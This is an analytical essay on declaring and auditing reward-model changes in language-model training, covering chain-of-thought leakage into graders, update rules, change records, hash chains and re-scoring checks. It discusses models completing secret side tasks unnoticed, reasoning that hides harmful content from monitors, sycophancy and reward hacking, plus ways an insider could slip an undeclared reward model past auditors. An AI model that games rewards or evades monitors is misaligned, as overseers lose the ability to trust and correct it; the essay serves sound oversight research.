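Redwood pointed out that this was at least the second such error at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear position on whether to avoid training on the chain of thought. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with later clarifying this.

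Anthropic's figures changed again in its August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The new estimates were 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger reads them as lower bounds and concludes that the problem was worse than Anthropic had thought. More models were involved, but the figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%. The two figures may count different things, since the August estimates cover only leaking episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

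Anthropic's view of the harm also changed. In April it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it reported a small warning sign from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the leaks had substantially damaged people's ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning.

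The August report also described two errors in the data that models learn to imitate. Anthropic had built a dataset to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so the model also learned to behave badly. Anthropic caught this during training and restarted from a point before it had used the dataset. In the other case, misconfigured filters failed to remove transcripts that Anthropic had meant to exclude, and no one noticed for several generations of models. Neither error involved a reward, but reward pathways also include weights and filters, and the code for these can likewise differ from the settings the developer believes are in use.

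### What a change record would have contained

A change record lists each reward-model version that a developer used. It could have left out both of OpenAI's incidents, since neither depended on replacing one reward model with another. To cover them, it would need an entry for every change to the reward pathway, including new signals, weights and inputs.

For GPT-4o, such a record would have contained the thumbs signal, its source, its weight, the date it came into use and who approved it. It could also have included the test results and the expert testers' doubts. OpenAI authorised every change, so an auditor would have found that the record matched the training run. The record would have made the cause easier to trace after the rollback, but it would have given no warning beforehand, because the harm came from the combination of changes and no one was testing for sycophancy.

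Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because three changes can form four groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. It would take less work to record how often the full reward reverses the primary signal's ranking on a fixed set of answer pairs. In the made-up example, this test would have shown no reversals after the first change and one after the second. Someone would still have to judge whether the reversals were bad, because a new signal that never caused any would be useless.

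In the chain-of-thought incidents, a record that relied on engineers' descriptions could have been honest and wrong. Someone would have written that the grader received only the final answer, because that was what they believed. A log of the exact text sent to each grader would have contained the evidence, provided that someone looked for it. Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs would probably have exposed the error that affected 8% of episodes, if the inspector knew to look for chains of thought. If a share p of episodes has the error, the chance that n random samples include at least one is

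$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of episodes with the error | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | More than 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | Upper limit that Anthropic's new controls aim for | 10% | About 3,000 |
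| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood's estimate is therefore sound for Mythos Preview. Redwood also thought that noticing the problem earlier, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, should have taken only a few hours of work. But if the August figure of 0.2% is roughly right, a check of 100 samples from Opus 4.6 would probably have found nothing. Random sampling also doesn't focus on the end of training, where the smallest error occurred and where Redwood thinks it could still have affected behaviour.

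Redwood's other suggestion is to take a recorded trajectory, change only the chain of thought, and rerun the reward code to see whether the score changes. This scales better because software can repeat the test thousands of times without anyone reading a transcript. Graders can give slightly different scores to the same text, so the test can only detect effects larger than that variation. It would also pass a grader that received the chain of thought but ignored it, so it can supplement the log of inputs but not replace it.

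Neither method would measure what the policy had learned from the error, and the effects may carry over to later runs. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI and thinks that inherited habits may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The record of a model's own training could therefore contain no errors, even though the model learned some of its reasoning habits from an earlier model whose grader could see its reasoning.

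## What must a declaration say if the reward model will change?

A developer that intends to refresh its reward model could describe its training to an auditor in three ways. It could name one reward model, list all the versions after the run, or fix an update rule in advance and keep a change record during the run. The update rule, which is part of the declaration, sets out when and how the reward model may change. The third option takes the most work for the developer, but it lets the auditor check each change against the rule.

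### One model, a list or a rule

A declaration that names one reward model works as long as the developer keeps using that model. The developer commits to the model file, trains the policy and can later show that its fingerprint matches. The declaration becomes false the first time the developer refreshes the model, even if nobody did anything wrong. The developer could file a new declaration for each version, but that is equivalent to declaring a list of models one at a time.

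Listing the versions afterwards avoids this problem because it commits the developer to very little. Suppose a manager replaces the usual labellers halfway through a run with five colleagues who prefer answers that praise the company. The list is still accurate as long as it includes the new version with the correct dates and data. An auditor might object to the change but couldn't say that it contradicted the declaration.

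With an update rule, the auditor can also check whether the recorded changes followed the rule. In the same example, if the rule had named the labelling company, the manager would have broken it, and an accurate record would show that. The developer has to commit to the rule before the run starts, because otherwise someone could write it afterwards to fit the changes.

The nearest published scheme is a documentation template from *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that designers keep a living document about what their system optimises. Designers record the dates when a reward function was active, how they scaled its terms, how often they retrain each component, and what performance standards apply. The template ends with a changelog that dates and explains each update. The team drew up an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot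 that Meta released in August 2022.

A Reward Report would make a good list, but it does not limit what a developer may change. Its "update triggers" are events that should prompt designers to revisit the document, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. They don't determine when someone may alter the reward. That is reasonable for a template meant to help designers and the public think through the effects of a deployed system, but catching an insider requires firmer limits on changes.

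The main objection to an update rule is that developers can't foresee what they will need to change. Meta's character-chatbot team revised its annotators' questions in response to failures it had only just noticed, and a rule against doing so might have made the product worse. A rule such as "we revise instructions when appropriate" would allow such revisions, but it is too vague for anyone to break. A developer could instead allow revisions on the condition that labellers apply the old and new questions to the same 500 pairs of answers and record how many preferences change. The developer could then respond to unforeseen problems while still producing evidence about each revision.

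### What the update rule should fix

The rule should name who or what may label comparisons, the labelling instructions, where the questions come from, and which policy versions may write the answers. Even if the instructions stay the same, a developer can change what earns a reward by changing the labellers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers under a shared rubric. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews traced consistent differences between them to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than noise.

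A declaration must describe filters just as precisely. Before training their policy, Hong and colleagues collected about 65,000 answers to maths problems from 11 language models. A rule-based checker and another language model labelled each answer as right or wrong, and the team kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. The discarded answers probably included many correct ones in formats that the checker couldn't read. Describing the data as "labelled by two automatic checkers" would be accurate, but it would omit the filter that removed about a tenth of the answers.

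For training, the rule should identify the code, starting weights and settings, such as the learning rate. It should also specify whether each reward model learns from all the comparisons so far or only the newest, how the developer combines old and new reward models, and where the policy restarts. Wolf and colleagues varied these choices.

A trigger defines when a refresh may happen. It could be a fixed number of steps or a measurement, such as the reward model's agreement with labellers on new answers. A measurement needs a stated sample size and schedule. Otherwise, an engineer who wants a refresh could repeat the test until it gives a low enough result by chance.

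A candidate reward model may replace the current version only if it passes the acceptance tests. An obvious test is whether it correctly predicts people's choices on a minimum percentage of held-out comparisons. If the threshold is 70%, a score of 69.96% passes or fails depending on rounding. Stating the threshold as a count, such as "at least 700 of 1,000", avoids this problem.

A test on stored answers has a deeper weakness, because the candidate reward model will train a policy that may write quite different answers. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training a 3-billion-parameter policy for 600 steps with a length penalty subtracted for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, and the policy's score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have accepted the change. But the policy also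 expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

They also prove a general version of the result. Under their assumptions, no score on a fixed set of stored answers can reliably separate a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every stored answer. They propose optimising against the corrected reward from at least two reference policies, then measuring the resulting answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. An update rule could require a short trial run of this kind before each refresh. That seems practical when refreshes are weeks apart but not when they happen every few minutes.

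Somebody then has to let the candidate into the training run. In their position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a software gate that allows, blocks or quarantines a model file according to the evidence that comes with it. They report no tests of the gate and designed it mainly for files from outside suppliers, but it would also suit refreshes. A candidate that arrived without its test results would wait in quarantine while the old reward model stayed in use. The rule should also require approval from two people in named roles, at least one of whom did not help train the candidate.

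A declaration needs to define emergencies narrowly, or developers could call any inconvenient limit an emergency. The definition might cover a reward model that stops working and a policy that has demonstrably started to exploit its reward. In either case, the developer could be allowed to pause the run or return to a version that has already passed the tests, and would have to notify the auditor within a day. An untested replacement would still have to go through the gate. Cursor's engineers may have been right to act quickly when they changed Composer's reward function to stop the model from avoiding edits, but this rule would have required them to pause or revert first.

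Some changes should require a new declaration before they take effect, including a new source of labels, a new component of the reward, a different way of normalising scores, a weaker acceptance test, and any amendment to the rule itself. The existing rule would cover new comparisons from the declared labellers and new weights that declared code has fitted to those comparisons. US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act have similar provisions for changes agreed in advance.

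### What each entry in the record should contain

Two published schemes supply many of the fields for a change record. Tan and colleagues list six kinds of training claim: the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the computing hardware, and run details such as start and end times. A signature ties the claims to the fingerprint of the finished model, so nobody can reuse them for a different file.

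*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses hardware to produce the statement. Training takes place inside a protected area of a processor that the machine's other software can't alter, and the processor then signs the fingerprints of the model, its architecture, its training data and its configuration together. A separate attestation ties a model to its accuracy on a particular test set, and another covers the make-up of a dataset, such as the ratio of men to women. A developer could adapt the dataset attestation to show the share of comparisons from each group of labellers. The team tested the system on models of up to about 15 million parameters, roughly a fifth the size of the smallest reward models in Wolf's experiments, so its overhead for large reward models is unknown.

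These schemes describe how one model was made. They include little about how several models took turns training another, and most of the additional fields in the table record this.

| Field | Closest published field | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Tan and colleagues; Duddu and colleagues | Which file the entry describes |
| Fingerprints of comparison data, instructions and filters | Both, for the data | Whether the labels came from a permitted source |
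| Code, settings and software environment | Tan and colleagues; Duddu and colleagues, in part | Whether the declared procedure produced the weights |
| Acceptance-test results | Duddu and colleagues, for accuracy | Whether the version qualified for use |
| Reason for the refresh | Gilbert and colleagues' changelog | Whether a permitted trigger occurred |
| Parent version | None | Which earlier weights it started from |
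| Rejected candidates and their results | None | How many attempts came before the one that passed |
| First and last policy step served | Gilbert and colleagues ask for dates | Which part of the policy's training it influenced |
| Mixing weights and formula | Gilbert and colleagues ask how designers scaled the terms | How much the version counted towards the reward |
| Normalisation | None for reward scores | How strongly its scores pushed the policy |
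| KL coefficient and reference policy | None by name | What limited the policy's movement |
| Approvers | Tan and colleagues allow for a signer's identity | Who accepted responsibility for the change |

A test result is hard to interpret without a record of the rejected candidates. If a candidate's true accuracy is 68% and the rule requires at least 700 correct predictions out of 1,000, the candidate has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If a team trains ten candidates of this quality and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. An entry with only the successful result would not show whether the team had tested one candidate or ten.

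The step numbers should refer to when the reward model scored the answers, because some systems score an answer well before they train on it. Dates are a poor substitute because a run may cover thousands of steps one day and none the next, while engineers repair a fault.

Signatures and a chain of fingerprints linking each entry to the one before it would make later alterations easier to detect.

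### Why the numbers around the reward model matter

A developer who refreshes a reward model can train the policy much harder than before without changing any declared setting.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. For a question x, the reward model can add any constant C(x) to the scores of all the answers without changing that difference:

$$[R(x,a)+C(x)]-[R(x,b)+C(x)] = R(x,a)-R(x,b)$$

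The comparisons therefore can't determine C(x), as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Two versions of the reward model fitted to the same data may differ in this constant on every question.

The second property concerns the policy. If π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting policy give answer y, the total reward for one question, including the KL penalty, is

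$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is R(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − λ, must therefore be equal for all answers. Rearranging this for two answers gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\lambda}$$

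where π* is the best policy. A constant added to both scores cancels out. Multiplying both scores by c has the same effect as replacing λ with λ/c, because the exponent becomes c(R(a) − R(b))/λ.

In the earlier example of two answers scoring 2 and 1, the best policy gives the better one about 40% of the time when λ is 1. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises the share to 65%, the same as halving λ would.

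A refresh could easily widen the gaps between scores without changing how the answers rank. This may happen if a developer hires labellers who agree with one another more often, because a wider gap predicts greater agreement. Doubling a one-point gap, for example, raises the predicted share of people who choose the better answer from 73% to 88%. The old and new reward models would do equally well on any test of ranking, and the declared value of λ would stay the same.

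Normalisation can remove the difference in scale, though some methods create new problems. Hong's rescaling within each group of answers cancels a common multiplier, while whitening rescales a whole batch at once. In a batch of two questions, each with answers scoring 2 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so whitening turns each one-point gap into a gap of 2. If a refreshed model adds 10 to both scores for one question, its fit doesn't change, but the standard deviation rises to about 5 and each gap shrinks to about 0.2. This reduces the pressure on the policy by a factor of ten.

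When a run combines reward models, a change in the scale of one also changes the balance between them. Suppose the reward is the average of a helpfulness score and a safety score. One answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for an average of 1.0, and a safer answer scores 1 and 1.2, for an average of 1.1. If a refresh doubles the helpfulness scores, the averages become 2.0 and 1.6, so the less safe answer gets the higher reward even though the mixing weights are still one half each.

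The formula matters as much as the weights. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% and 99% of the time. If the developer adds the raw scores, the two answers tie. Wang's team instead subtracts the reference answer's score and applies a function that gives diminishing credit for very high scores. With a KL coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy then gives the first answer about 1.8 times as often as the second. For helpfulness, they estimated the reference score from 64 answers by the starting policy. A developer who refreshed the reward model but kept the old reference scores would be subtracting numbers on a different scale, so the record should include those scores too.

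Nor does λ mean much unless the auditor knows which policy the penalty measures distance from. Suppose that a developer resets the reference to the current policy at each refresh, and that training reaches the best policy each time. After three reward models, the result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(R_1(y)+R_2(y)+R_3(y))/\lambda}$$

The two retired reward models affect the best policy as much as the current one, R₃, does. If the reference had stayed at the starting policy, the best policy would depend only on R₃.

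When the reward model stays the same, resetting the reference for the second stage has the same optimum as halving λ, and resetting it again for the third has the same optimum as dividing the original λ by three. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering λ on that schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but resetting the reference worked better still. The two methods are equivalent only if training converges, and real training often stops earlier. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, at which the optimal policy would almost always choose a response that scored one point higher than the alternative. In their runs, the number of steps and the learning rate must also have limited how far the policy moved, so an auditor needs both values too.

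### A worked run with three reward models

Consider an imaginary developer that trains a chat policy for 6,000 steps, the length of each round in Wolf's experiments. The other numbers are invented, and λ is large to keep the arithmetic manageable. Before the run, the developer commits to this rule:

1. One named company labels answers from the current policy, under version 4 of the instructions. Each reward model trains on all comparisons so far, with the same code and from the same base weights.
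2. A refresh requires at least 1,500 steps since the run began or the last refresh took effect. The current reward model must also have agreed with the labellers on fewer than 650 of 1,000 new comparisons, in a test held once every 500 steps or, after step 2,000, once every 100.
3. A candidate must agree with the labellers on at least 700 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. The team may test three candidates per refresh, each on a fresh sample.
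4. The training code divides each version's scores by that version's spread on a probe set, which is a fixed collection of answers that every version scores. "Spread" means the average standard deviation among answers to the same question.
5. The reward model is the only source of reward. λ is 0.5, and the reference is always the starting policy.
6. The head of training and a member of the security team approve each version.

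The run produces three entries. The table leaves out the fingerprints of data and code, which match the rule in every case.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy steps served | 1–2,100 | 2,101–4,000 | 4,001–6,000 |
| Weights fingerprint begins | 7c1e | b02f | 49ad |
| Parent | Base weights | Base weights | Base weights |
| Comparisons used for training | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
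| Previous version's agreement with labellers | – | 631 of 1,000 | 642 of 1,000 |
| New version's acceptance test | 716 of 1,000 | 704 of 1,000 | 722 of 1,000 |
| Rejected candidates | None | One, with 688 | None |
| Mixing weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread on probe set | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Scores divided by | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approvers | Both | Both | Both |

The change to version 2 follows the rule. The old reward model had fallen below 650, enough steps had passed, and the second candidate cleared the threshold. The change to version 3 breaks the rule because the training code divided the new model's scores by 1.00, the figure for version 2, instead of the required 1.60. Version 3 did have a valid trigger and both approvals, and it did better on the acceptance test than either of the others.

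From step 4,001, every gap between scores was therefore 1.6 times as wide as it should have been. The developer was in effect training with a λ of 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31. If the starting policy chooses an answer over one alternative 20% of the time, and that answer should lead by one point after normalisation, the best policy under the rule would choose it 65% of the time. With the wrong divisor, the best policy would choose it 86% of the time.

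If the developer had named only version 1, an ordinary refresh would have made its declaration false from step 2,101. If it had promised only a list, all three entries would have satisfied that promise, including the one with the wrong divisor. Because it declared a rule, an auditor can identify step 4,001 as the point where training departed from the declaration. The record doesn't show whether someone forgot to update a setting or left it alone on purpose.

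Correcting the divisor at step 5,000 would only partly repair the run. It would restore the intended theoretical optimum, but the actual policy would already have trained for 1,000 steps under too much pressure. Wolf's over-optimised policies often failed to recover when training continued from them. The rule should require the safer remedy of returning to the policy saved at step 4,000 and repeating the run from there. Better still, the gate could compare the spread with the divisor before version 3 scores anything.

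### When the reward model changes at every step

Entries like these make little sense for Hong's system, where about 195 versions would each need a trigger, a test and two approvers. If the developer declares the updating procedure instead, the declaration has to list everything that goes into the procedure, and the developer has to save checkpoints at intervals.

For Hong's system, the declaration would identify the starting reward model, the rule-based checker, and the language model that rewrites correct answers as wrong ones, and its prompt. It would specify the order of the problems, the learning rates for both models, and the condition for skipping a problem. It would also need to include the random seeds, because chance affects which answers the policy writes and which correct answer the code picks.

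The declaration has to cover how scores become rewards, because even a small detail of that conversion could matter. Hong's code passes each raw score through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, before normalising within the group. The updates train the reward model only on differences between answers to the same problem, so they do not control the constant C(x), and the sigmoid is sensitive to that constant.

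Suppose three answers have raw scores of −2, 0 and 2. After the sigmoid and normalisation, these become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the middle answer is neutral. If later updates happen to add 4 to every raw score, the normalised scores become about −1.40, 0.55 and 0.85. The policy then learns to repeat the middle answer, even though the differences between raw scores, which the updates train on, have not changed. Hong's team does not report that this happened, but an auditor could look for it by tracking raw scores on a probe set.

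A declaration should also state whether and when the reference policy is reset. As written, Hong and colleagues' algorithm resets it to the current policy at the start of every iteration, so the KL penalty would restrain each update but put no fixed limit on how far the policy can move over the whole run. A declaration that gave only the KL coefficient would suggest a much firmer restraint.

Saving a checkpoint after each pass through the 10,000 problems would produce ten sets of files. Each set should include both the policy and the reward model, since the policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model. It should also include the state of both training algorithms and the position in the data, so that someone could restart the run from that point. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the unrecorded stretches between them but take more storage.

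The developer should also declare limits that would stop the run. Benchmark accuracy would be a poor basis for a limit because it barely moved in Hong's experiment. Limits on the average and spread of scores on the probe set, or on the share of problems that yield no valid training pair, might be more useful. If that share rose from 5% to 40%, for example, the reward model would be learning from a much narrower set of problems, even though the code still followed the declared procedure.

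When a system learns from live users, the developer can't declare the data in advance, but it can declare which reactions count and how the code turns them into rewards. It would then log the reactions as they arrive. If an engineer later decides to count a reaction differently, the procedure has changed and the developer needs a new declaration, even if the next checkpoint looks ordinary.

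## How can an auditor check the record against the training run?

An auditor needs to check whether anyone altered the change record after writing it, whether it lists every reward model used, and whether the listed models produced the rewards that trained the policy. Each check needs its own evidence, because an unaltered record can omit a version, and a complete list can be wrong about which version was scoring answers on a particular day.

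No published work appears to test these checks on a reward model that changes during a run. Most of the methods below come from software security or research on other kinds of training, so applying them to reward models is partly inference.

### Detecting later changes to the record

The usual tool is a hash chain. When the developer adds entry n, software computes its fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

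$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. In the imaginary run with three reward models, if someone later deletes the rejected candidate from the entry for version 2, the fingerprints of the entries for versions 2 and 3 both change.

The chain offers little protection if the developer holds the only copy, because an insider could edit an entry and recompute every later fingerprint almost instantly. Someone else has to hold the old fingerprints, so the developer could send the auditor the latest one, typically 32 bytes, each time a version goes into service. If someone later rewrote the chain, its fingerprints would no longer match the auditor's.

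The fingerprint's arrival time shows that the entry existed by then, but not that it was true. If the fingerprint arrives three days after the version went into service, someone had three days to choose what to write. The update rule should therefore require the developer to send the fingerprint before the version scores its first answer.

Short entries need an extra precaution because an auditor who knew the format could guess their contents by hashing every possible entry and seeing which hash matched. A 1,000-comparison test, for example, has only 1,001 possible results. The developer can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the number only when the auditor is entitled to read the entry.

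*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter version for rival states that want to check each other's AI work. Devices on a data centre's network cables send out only hashes, which both sides store. The devices don't timestamp the hashes, because someone could hide secrets in the last few digits of a timestamp, so each side records the arrival times itself.

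A file with a valid signature can still be out of date. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, addresses two attacks that exploit this. In a rollback attack, an attacker gets a computer to install an old version with a known flaw. The old version's signature is still valid, so the computer has to store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. In a freeze attack, an attacker stops news of a newer version from reaching the computer. The defense is a signed statement of the current version that expires soon, so the computer can raise an alarm if no new statement arrives in time.

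Both attacks could affect the reward server, the machines that run the reward model and return scores. In the imaginary run, someone could switch the server back to version 1 at step 3,000. The file would still have a matching fingerprint and both approvals, even though version 1 no longer agreed with the labellers often enough. A server that refused any entry numbered lower than its current one would reject the file. To return to an old version in an emergency, the developer could write a new, higher-numbered entry naming the old file. To prevent freezing, the server could fetch a newly signed statement every six hours and stop if it couldn't get one.

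Certificate Transparency addresses the risk that different people see different records. Websites identify themselves with certificates, and public logs list the certificates so that a website's owner can spot a forged one. The log's operator regularly signs a fingerprint of the whole log. An operator who keeps two conflicting logs has to sign inconsistent fingerprints, and anyone who has both can prove the conflict. But an insider could still show the auditor an entry with the correct divisor of 1.60 and the training team one with 1.00, and neither would notice unless they compared fingerprints.

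These logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree, so the operator can prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000 by supplying about 14 fingerprints (fewer than 500 bytes), without revealing the other entries.

Tan and colleagues propose signing training claims with Sigstore, an existing tool for signing software. For reward models, the signature should cover the file's fingerprint and not just its name, because a name such as "reward-model-latest" can point to a different file every day.

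### Finding versions that the record leaves out

A hash chain contains only the entries people put into it, so to find a missing entry, an auditor has to compare the record with other traces of the run.

An auditor can most easily start with the step numbers. In the imaginary run, the three versions covered all 6,000 steps, with no gaps or overlaps. If each step used 512 answers, the policy trained on 3,072,000 rewards. The reward server's log should show more scores than that. If the same server runs the four acceptance tests and 44 scheduled checks against the labellers, each with 1,000 pairs of answers, they add 96,000 scores, and the probe set adds a few more. A log with 3,300,000 scores would therefore have about 130,000 unexplained. These might come from retries after a fault, or from someone trying out an unrecorded candidate.

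Rewards that appear in the training log but not in the server's log would be more serious, because they must have come from somewhere else. To make the logs easy to compare, the server can give every score a unique number, which the training code stores with the reward it uses.

An insider who controls both logs can still make them agree. Cankaya's network devices would provide independent evidence, because the developer would have to explain the traffic they recorded. The developer would keep the original data and write a manifest matching the traffic hashes to particular files and requests. The verifier could later choose entries at random and have a secure facility on the developer's site repeat the work. Nobody has built the complete system, and training is harder to monitor than ordinary use of a model because the processors exchange enormous amounts of data. A developer could make auditing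 easier by running the reward server on separate machines, since it needs to exchange only answers and scores with the rest of the run.

An auditor who added up the computing power used might detect a large secret training run, but probably not a secret reward model. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model once on 50,000 comparisons, with 500 tokens in each answer, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is about 15 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s does that much work in about five seconds. Replacing one reward model with another of the same size would not change the total. Cankaya also expects overall totals to be too coarse and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

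### Re-scoring a sample of answers

An auditor can test whether version 2 of the reward model scored the answers from steps 2,101 to 4,000 by rerunning it on a sample of them and comparing the results with the logged scores. A reward model reads a finished answer in a single pass, so each check takes about as much compute as the original scoring.

The sampling formula for faulty grader inputs applies here too, with f as the share of rewards that came from an undeclared model. When f is 1%, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of that model's scores. When f is 0.001%, the chance drops to about 0.3%, and the auditor would need about 300,000 samples to raise it to 95%.

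The auditor can often do better by spreading the samples out. Checking one answer from every step would take 6,000 checks, or 0.2% of the rewards in the imaginary run. If the insider used an undeclared model for 60 consecutive steps, these checks would be certain to include 60 of its scores. If the insider replaced 30 isolated scores instead, the same checks would have only about a 6% chance of including one.

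The undeclared score must also differ from the declared model's score by more than the auditor's tolerance. If a share q of the undeclared scores differ by that much, the chance of detection with n samples is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1-(1-fq)^n$$

Suppose an undeclared model replaced the declared one for the entire run but gave a noticeably different score to only one answer in a thousand. A check of 300 answers would have a 26% chance of exposing the replacement.

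The auditor needs some tolerance because the same model can give slightly different scores to the same answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software and the number of answers processed at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and wrote 80 different responses, even though it always chose the token it rated most probable. Mixture-of-experts models can also vary because they send each token through only some of their parts, and the choice can depend on what else is in the batch.

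Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that sell access to a language model run the version they advertise. They set the tolerance by running the declared model on every acceptable type of hardware and measuring how much the results vary, and they flag a batch only if it falls outside that range. When they used the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits, with almost no errors. Allowing two types of processor widened the accepted range. For one 30-billion-parameter model, this made it harder to detect a small change in sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

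These methods would probably work for reward models, but an auditor would have to remeasure the tolerances. Scoring is simpler to check because it doesn't involve choosing tokens at random, but the auditor has only one score per answer to compare, instead of the hundreds of tokens in a written answer. Logging some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a score, could provide more evidence. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a compact log of the 128 largest activation values at every 32nd token. Karvonen and colleagues report that its tolerance is too loose to catch small changes such as compression. Their own activation fingerprints caught 4-bit compression from two tokens.

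A safe tolerance also depends on the training settings. Suppose an insider adds 0.01 to the scores of certain answers and the tolerance is 0.02. If λ is 0.5, the best policy's odds of choosing such an answer over an alternative rise by 2%. If λ is 0.001, the value Bai's team used, they rise in theory by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Rescaling scores within a group of answers can also magnify a small bias. Four answers that score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 train the policy on about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if the last answer had scored 1.50. An auditor can detect a small bias that affects every answer by averaging the differences over a large sample, but a bias limited to one subject could easily disappear in the average.

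The developer has to commit to the logged scores before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, someone could correct the chosen entries before the auditor checks them. Cankaya would also withhold the claimed result from the machine that repeats the calculation, because tampered software could return that result without doing the calculation.

The auditor should also repeat the rest of the reward pathway. In the imaginary run, version 3's raw scores would all match, because the mistake was in the divisor. Recomputing the final rewards from the raw scores would reveal the mistake at step 4,001 and take almost no compute.

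Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes it harder to match scores to reward model versions. Some machines write and score answers while others train the policy, so version 1 of the reward model might score an answer that the policy trains on only after the refresh to version 2. An auditor who chose the version by training step would re-score that answer with version 2 and find a false mismatch. Each logged score therefore needs the fingerprint of the reward model that produced it, and the log should also identify the policy version that wrote the answer.

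### Re-running parts of training

Re-scoring can show that a file produced certain scores, but not that the developer trained it on the declared comparisons. An auditor can check the training by repeating part of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Data and proposes a scheme in which the developer gives the auditor the data, the code, the settings and a series of saved checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

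Rounding means that the weights won't match exactly, so the comparison needs a scale. If W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ the recorded result and Ŵ₁ the auditor's result, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_1 - W_1\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_1-W_0\rVert+\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert\right)}$$

The auditor can rerun the training and calculate the error by dividing the distance between the two runs' final weights by the average distance that training moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The auditor can set the tolerance for this error by repeating honest training several times.

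A dishonest developer might train on secret data and then invent other data that appears to lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues make this difficult by deriving the random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one comparison would rearrange all the others. A reward model usually starts from existing weights, so for a refresh the seed would mainly determine the order of the data.

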